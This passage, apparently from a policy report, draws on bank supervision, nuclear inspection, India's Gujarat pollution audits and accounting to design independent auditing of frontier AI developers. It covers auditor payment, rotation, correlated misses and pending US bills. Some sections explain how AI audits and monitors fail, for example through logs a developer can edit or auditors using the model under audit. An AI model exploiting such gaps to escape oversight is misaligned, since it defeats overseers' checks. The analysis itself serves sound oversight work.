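For the 2009 report, several people told Beim that supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had been less aggressive in finding problems and following up on them. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim said that senior officers at the New York Fed asked him to remove this remark from the report. They gave no argument for removing it, and he refused.

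If capture can begin within three weeks, rotating examiners between banks every few years would be too late to prevent it. But the remark was one person's impression, and it may describe newcomers adopting the attitudes of their colleagues at the agency rather than befriending bank staff, in which case the problem would be the agency's own culture.

The report became public through a lawsuit by Carmen Segarra, who said the New York Fed had fired her for following the report's recommendations, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs and lost the job after seven months. She said she had concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and that her superiors pressed her to soften that conclusion. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings.

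The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra for poor performance. Her superior had also objected that Goldman's website described a policy on conflicts of interest. The two could have disagreed in good faith, since a firm can have a policy that is inadequate. A federal judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014 because the law she relied on did not cover her complaint, so the ruling did not settle whether the Fed had treated her fairly.

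In *Senate Hearing 113-570* (U.S. Senate), on the New York Fed's examination teams, a senator quoted a Fed official who said in 2011 that better supervisory rules help only if day-to-day supervision is well executed. The accounts of a few former employees cannot establish how common deference to banks was. But the dispute of Segarra, a New York Fed examiner, was with her superiors, and Goldman had no power to dismiss her. An examiner whom the bank cannot fire may still fear an employer that wants good relations with the bank.

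#### Different examiners at the same banks

Better evidence comes from smaller US banks with a state licence. State and federal agencies take turns carrying out the main examination of many of these banks at preset intervals. In a 2014 study, Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same banks under the same rules.

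Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks reported worse loans and held more capital under federal examiners. More banks failed in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners. Because examinations followed a fixed schedule, it is unlikely that federal examiners visited the banks at worse times.

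State agencies seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and differences in resources also mattered to some extent. The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were more lenient because they hoped for jobs at local banks. The results show that an examiner's employer can influence a judgement without anyone seeking personal gain. The finding that federal examiners are tougher was convenient for the New York Fed, a federal supervisor where Lucca worked, but the comparison within each bank is still strong evidence.

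Close supervision can be useful even if it is imperfect. In 1983 a regulator of savings institutions moved an office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, and most of the office's supervisory staff did not move. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in 2021 that institutions in the affected region then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere.

#### When the regulator needs the bank

Compulsory fees can recreate some of the client-pays problem if a company can choose its regulator. Before 2011, US lenders could do this by changing their type of licence, and several agencies were funded by the fees. The savings bank Washington Mutual paid 12 to 15 per cent of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. A Senate investigation found that the regulator had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but took little forceful action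 until shortly before the bank failed. The examiners knew enough to act, but their agency had little reason to upset its largest payer.

Governments can also narrow examiners' work without any individual bank dismissing them. Government examiners are independent of the banks they examine, but not of politicians whom the industry can lobby. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August 2026 two federal agencies told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far they may look back. This focus can save examiners from wasting time on paperwork. But the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

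### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) places resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they watch operations as they happen and can enter almost any part of the plant without notice. Unlike bank examiners' reports, most of their findings are public, so outsiders can compare them with what later goes wrong.

The NRC has long limited an inspector's stay at one plant to seven years. Rotation breaks up the long relationships that, in Tirole's account, make collusion easier. But the NRC also loses knowledge, because each new inspector has to learn the plant's equipment and practices. It can reduce this loss by assigning two inspectors and replacing them at different times. Seven years would be far too long at an AI developer, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only four years ago.

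Resident inspectors do not always catch serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the cooling water. The damage had built up over years while inspectors were stationed at the plant.

The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare the operator the cost of an early shutdown. NRC headquarters made the decision, so rotating the resident inspectors would have made no difference. Officials at headquarters had no contract with the operator to lose, but they could easily estimate the cost of a shutdown, while the danger was uncertain.

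### When each layer leaves the work to the other

An outside evaluator adds most to a developer's own testing when it notices what the internal team overlooks. As with two reviewers, independent checks that each miss 20 per cent of faults together miss only 4 per cent. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a standard formula to describe what happens when the misses are correlated. If both checks miss a fault with the same probability *m*, the chance that neither finds it is

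*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With *m* at 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12 per cent of faults. With a correlation of 1, they miss 20 per cent, so the outside check finds nothing new.

An evaluator is likely to miss the same faults as the developer if it uses the developer's tests, data or AI models. For example, if an evaluator searches a developer's records with the model it is evaluating, the model may fail to recognise the same fault in both roles. Separate tools reduce this risk but may not remove it, because some problems are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together much more often than chance would predict.

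An outside evaluator can make the internal team less careful. Suppose the team finds 80 per cent of faults when it works alone, and the evaluator finds 30 per cent of whatever the team misses. If the team keeps up its effort, together they find 86 per cent. If the team relaxes and finds only 50 per cent of faults, the total falls to 65 per cent, less than the team found alone. Adding the evaluator increases the total only if the team still finds more than about 71 per cent.

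The auditors of online platforms came close to this kind of reliance when they declined to judge compliance with duties that the European Commission was already investigating. Embedded evaluators could become similarly reliant if they assumed that the developer's own staff had covered the basic tests.

A second layer of oversight also needs its own right to investigate. At Washington Mutual, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures customers' deposits, was supposed to back up the main regulator. Under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC could examine the bank itself only after showing that the bank posed a heightened risk. It needed the bank's data to show this, but the main regulator resisted its requests. An AI evaluator that is allowed to investigate only after the developer's safety team has raised a concern would have the same difficulty.

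Random blind rechecks and planted errors can keep both internal and external overseers careful, as they can with two reviewers. The external overseer would also have to tell the board what the internal team missed, so that the team has a reason to look carefully.

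## Ways of appointing, paying and rotating external auditors

The strongest evidence that new rules can make client-paid auditors more honest comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In 2009 and 2010, economists and the state's pollution regulator stopped some factories from choosing their own auditors, and the auditors' reports became much more truthful.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water, and report to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around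 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
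- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. These visits showed how often the auditors there reported false results.

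| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' dust and soot readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust and soot readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for dust and soot, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The new system eliminated most, but not all, of the false reporting. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully where the researchers had assigned them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest firms.

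About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the regulator imposed severe penalties mainly for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. The average reduction also depends on a few very dirty factories under the old system. It fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

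### Why the parts of the reform need each other

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Pay for accuracy started a year later, so there is some evidence on its separate effect. Reported pollution jumped just as it began, but all the assigned auditors received it, so there was no comparison group.

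Assigning auditors, paying them a fixed fee and re-checking their reports probably work better together. In the earlier example of a client-paid auditor with only two other clients, a tailored report was worth 2.27 million to the auditor, and exposure would cost it 7.58 million. If re-checks exposed 20 per cent of tailored reports, the expected loss would be only 1.52 million, so tailoring would still be profitable. Re-checks would have to expose 30 per cent to make it unprofitable. If the client cannot dismiss the auditor, a favourable report no longer protects any future income. But without re-checks, an assigned auditor can still keep the fixed fee and invent the readings.

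Gujarat was well suited to re-checks because the colleges used the same methods at the same chimneys and pipes, the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, and the colleges never audited these factories. In some ways an AI model is easier to re-test than a factory, because a stored version does not change between visits. But the developer has to keep that version, its settings and the auditor's test records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

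Much of an AI audit depends on judgement. Two honest auditors can disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and no measurement can settle which of them is right. If auditors earned more for accurate test scores, they might spend less time on questions that can't be scored, such as whether managers ignored a warning.

Re-checking audits can still help when they involve judgement. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects samples of audit firms' work, but some countries barred its inspectors. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more willing than those it could not to warn that a client might fail and to report weak accounting controls. An AI regulator could similarly inspect auditors' files for tests that they planned and then dropped.

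India has since adopted part of the Gujarat model nationally. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules under which environmental auditors receive their assignments at random. The rules leave fees and the method of payment to later guidelines, which could restore much of the old incentive if they let factories negotiate the fee. Another clause lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the business under audit) among an auditor's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine auditors' credibility.

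### Compulsory rotation

Rotation makes a client worth less to an auditor. In the earlier example, five more years with a client were worth 3.79 million, but a single remaining year would be worth 0.91 million. The next auditor may also find what the last one missed.

An auditor who must give up one client still wants to attract another, and a reputation for leniency can help. The three-year limit in Gujarat did not prevent widespread false reporting, because each factory could also choose the next auditor.

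Rotation also means losing expertise. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years since the 1970s. In a 2015 study, Mara Cameran and colleagues found that new auditors spent about 17 per cent more hours than usual on the first audit but charged 16 per cent less, and that audit quality was lower in the first three years after a change. The discount resembles low-balling, and rotation gives firms more opportunities to do it.

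Suppose an AI auditor finds 50 per cent of serious problems in its first year with a developer, 65 per cent in the second and 80 per cent in each later year. An auditor who changes every three years finds 65 per cent on average, and one who stays for ten years finds 75.5 per cent. If the long-serving auditor reports 70 per cent of what it finds, the rotating one must report more than 81 per cent for the public to hear about as many problems.

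AI changes so quickly that some of an auditor's knowledge soon becomes useless, so less is lost when auditors rotate. Knowing which employees to ask and which logs are unreliable probably stays useful for longer. A developer could keep the audit firm but change the person in charge, as US listed companies do every five years. That breaks up friendships without losing everything the firm has learned, but the firm still wants to keep the client.

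### Auditors assigned by the regulator

After it emerged that Daewoo Shipbuilding had hidden large losses, South Korea passed a law that lets listed companies choose their auditor for six years but then requires them to accept one assigned by the financial regulator for three. Assignments under this system began with the accounts for 2020. An auditor in its sixth year knows that it may soon be replaced by one the client did not choose, and that the new auditor will have little reason to cover up old mistakes.

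The best-known evidence is older and comes from companies to which the regulator already assigned auditors, such as those with a high risk of misleading accounts. Jeong-Bon Kim and Cheong Yi found in 2009 that these companies manipulated their earnings less than those that chose their own auditors. However, the regulator did not select the companies at random, and they may have behaved better because they knew it was watching them.

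Companies complain that assigned auditors charge more, since the companies can no longer threaten to hire someone cheaper. Higher fees may be justified, because a fee can be too low to pay for an honest audit, as in Gujarat. But a company that can't choose its auditor can also be overcharged, so the regulator has to control fees as well. In 2024 South Korea's regulator announced plans to temporarily exempt companies with good audit governance from assignment. This could reward well-run companies, but it also gives every company a reason to lobby for an exemption.

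Random assignment works only if there are enough qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the organisations specialising in safety tests of the most capable models had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. If five organisations could audit a developer, but two have staff who recently worked there and two others are busy, only one is left and the developer can predict the choice. A regulator might do better to match auditors to developers by expertise and publish its reasons, as long as the developer has no veto.

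### Joint audits

French companies that publish group accounts must appoint at least two separate audit firms, which divide the work, review each other's share and sign one report. A company that wants to silence a critical auditor still has to deal with a second firm that has seen the evidence. If the firms' contracts end in different years, one can be replaced while the other retains its knowledge of the company.

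Research does not show that joint audits are generally better. Denmark abolished compulsory joint audits in 2005, which allowed researchers to compare the two systems. Cédric Lesage, Nicole Ratzinger-Sakel and Jaana Kettunen reported in 2017 that joint audits had been more expensive but found no clear difference in the quality of companies' accounts. In 2014, Mingcherng Deng and colleagues had used a model to show that joint audits can even lower audit quality, because each firm may leave work to the other.

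AI developers may have more use for joint audits than ordinary companies do, because few organisations understand biological weapons, computer security and corporate governance equally well. But the auditors need to fail in different ways. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent opinions that *n* equally skilled auditors provide:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

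where *ρ* is again the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, two auditors are worth 1.33 independent ones and five are worth 1.67. No number of auditors is worth more than two. A developer that pays for several auditors who all search its records with the same AI model may therefore get little for its money.

### Waiting periods and shares

A waiting period discourages auditors from taking a job with a client straight after an audit. Under US law, an audit firm cannot audit a listed company if one of the company's top executives worked on the company's audit while at that firm within the past year. The auditor can still take the job, but the company must then change audit firms. A similar rule could suit AI developers in California, where courts rarely enforce contracts that forbid people from joining another employer.

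Studies disagree on whether oversight suffers when auditors and rating analysts take jobs with the companies they assess. Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams found in 2004 that companies with former partners of their audit firm in senior posts had more suspicious accounts. Marshall Geiger, David North and Brendan O'Connell found no such pattern in 2005. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia reported in 2016 that credit rating analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers. But Elisabeth Kempf found in 2020 that analysts who later moved to investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues, perhaps because accuracy had helped them get the job.

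A long waiting period might discourage good people from becoming AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that someone who has recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical part of its audit without leading it. They acknowledge that this specialist could do all the real work while someone else leads in name only, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

They take a similar approach to shares, because many experts own part of an AI company and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. The lead auditor should own no direct stake in the company under audit, while other team members may keep theirs if they disclose it. Because the rule is based on title rather than influence, a biologist on the team who disclosed $2 million in shares could still decide whether a model's answers are dangerous. It would be safer to bar shareholders from any judgement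 that could change the audit's conclusion. The ban also does not cover a lead auditor's shares in a competitor, which could give them a reason to be too harsh.

Former employees of an unlisted company often cannot sell their shares until it organises a sale. If the company decides who can take part, an auditor who used to work there and still holds shares depends on its goodwill as well as on the share price.

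### Limits on income from one client

Brundage and colleagues say that audit firms should not depend materially on a single client, which other fields often define as getting more than 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees from that client. They don't propose a number for AI, and they accept that the limit may have to be higher because there are so few leading developers.

An audit firm whose clients all pay equal fees needs at least seven of them to keep each below 15 per cent of its income, and more than ten to keep each below 10 per cent. In December 2026 six companies agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, names them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. A firm whose only income was equal fees from these six would earn nearly 17 per cent of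 it from each.

A specialist audit firm could stay under the limit by adding smaller AI companies as clients or selling other services, but consulting for the same developers would bring back the conflict the limit is meant to reduce. Large consultancies would easily meet the limit, even if the partner in charge of the audit depended entirely on one developer for income. A second limit on each partner's own income from a client would address that.

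Staying below the limit doesn't guarantee honesty either. In the earlier example, where readers discovered only 2 per cent of tailored reports, honesty was more profitable only if the auditor had at least 30 other clients, with each client providing about 3 per cent of its income.

### Making auditors liable

If people harmed by an AI system could sue an auditor who had carelessly approved it, auditors would face more risk in writing a lenient report. They may respond by working harder, but they may also offer fewer conclusions. The accounting firms' refusal to judge whether online platforms met some of their duties may partly reflect a fear of being sued.

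The Dodd-Frank Act, a US law of 2010, made credit rating agencies easier to sue. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include their ratings in official offering documents, which briefly halted the market for some securities until the regulator waived the requirement to include them. The agencies also became more cautious without becoming more accurate. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found in 2015 that, after the law, corporate bond ratings were lower, there were more false warnings, and downgrades gave investors less information.

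Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established methods. The standards for this protection must be precise, or auditors could use it to excuse poor work. They also propose that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a developer withholds evidence without a good reason. This would give auditors less opportunity to abstain on the most important question and give developers a reason to cooperate.

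### Paying auditors from a common fund

A common fund can pay auditors without letting the audited company choose them. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that each leading developer contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that this would have been about $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them between developers. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and developers that retaliated would face sanctions.

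The contribution would not depend on an assessment's result, and an assessor who criticised one developer could still get work on another. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, to provide the initial funding. If contributions are voluntary, developers can pressure the fund's managers instead of individual assessors. If one of six equal contributors threatened to leave after a harsh report, the fund would risk losing a sixth of its income, and its managers might choose a gentler assessor next time.

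A compulsory levy would remove that threat. US listed companies already have to pay most of the PCAOB's budget, regardless of its findings. A levy would not give assessors access to a developer's models, so the law would have to require that too. It also matters who appoints the fund's board, because a board of former AI executives could favour the companies without taking money from them.

Brundage and colleagues discuss other possible payers, including regulators, business customers and insurers. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have reason to want an honest audit. But an insurer whose policy covers at most $1 billion in damage gains nothing from distinguishing a $10 billion disaster from a $100 billion one. Koivula and Tlaie also point out that AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents because they could affect many countries at once.

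*Frontier AI Auditing* does not recommend any of these models, because there is so little evidence on them beyond studies like the Gujarat experiment. It calls for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write it, and these organisations would probably benefit from new sources of funding. As the year ends, the White House agreement still relies on developers to hire their own auditors. The agreement is not binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor. The companies got about four weeks to hire auditors, which favours firms they already know.

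### Grading an auditor's independence

Even if an audit cannot be fully independent, readers can be told how independent it was. The September 2026 scheme by Ghanem and Al-Bander grades audits on who controls the auditor, how reliable the evidence is, and how separate the auditor's AI tools are from the system under audit.

Because the lowest grade counts, the scheme helps expose reforms that fix only one weakness. A common fund could make auditors more independent, but their audits would still get a low grade if they relied on logs that the developer could edit. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated that an internal team would report only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle find if it audited an AI agent using a second agent from the same model family and the provider's own logs. The calculation assumes, among other things, that 90 per cent of the second agent's misses come from weaknesses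 the two agents share, so the figure is not a measurement of real audits.

A tamper-proof record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a check of public web addresses in which 82 responses had to be excluded because the software might have read only part of each page. They therefore want auditors to state, alongside the grades, what each important record covers and leaves out.

The grades leave out some of the most important incentives. An auditor who hopes for a job at the developer could still get the top grade for control, because that grade depends on appointment, payment and access. The grades also don't measure whether the auditor asked the right questions. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit provides only "well-attested irrelevance".

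### Three proposals in the US Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
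|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards before internal or external use |
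| Status | Not law | Not law | Discussion draft |

How well the FRONTIER and MONITOR proposals work depends largely on who chooses and pays the verification organisations. If developers can pick any approved organisation, those organisations could compete on leniency, as New York's garages did. MONITOR's approval requirement would let the regulator question a weak report before release, but only if the regulator has enough staff of its own to notice the weakness.

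The SAFE AI Act avoids the client-pays arrangement by having the government test AI models. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give developers a stronger reason to want accurate tests. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, developers could still choose their own evaluators unless state law required otherwise.

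The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act announced an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). One of them, Maloy, is the only Republican behind any of the three current proposals. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, had more bipartisan support. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, wanted national audit standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

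None of the three is likely to become law soon. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again.

Developers are also trying to influence the rules for their own oversight. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Companies often know best which rules would work in practice, but they also benefit from weak ones, and they have less need to capture auditors later if they help decide what auditors may demand.

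### Pressure on public evaluators

A government evaluator depends on the support of politicians rather than on a developer's business. The Commerce Department already has a centre for testing advanced AI, CAISSI. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (republished by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

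Staff who discuss a finding with political officials before it is final can learn which conclusion those officials would welcome. The resulting pressure could help a company whose success the administration wants to advertise, or hurt one that has annoyed it. Still, the White House has good reasons to want test results quickly, especially if a model could endanger national security, and an informal reporting line does not prove that anyone has interfered with a test.

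All three proposals would put the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which promotes American business as well as regulating parts of it. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought promotion had weakened its attention to safety. A separate AI agency would have a clearer purpose, but it would take longer to set up and would have fewer allies to defend its budget.

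Public evaluators may also hope to work for the companies they test. The main US federal pay scale ends just below $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI developers pay experienced researchers. In a 2018 study of US patent examiners, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Career hopes may also have the opposite effect. In a 2015 study of a US financial regulator, Ed deHaan and colleagues reported that lawyers who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement cases, which may have demonstrated their skill. AI developers may also reward toughness, but they have less reason to hire someone who delayed a launch over a doubtful fault.

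Firms that hire a regulator's staff can defeat even random re-checks. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG began recruiting from its regulator, the PCAOB, and some of the recruits obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff then improved the files for those audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. If government evaluators moved to an AI developer in the same way, they could tell it which models, logs or tests their former colleagues would examine next. Their former agency would have to impose a waiting period and also change its test plans whenever someone left for a developer.
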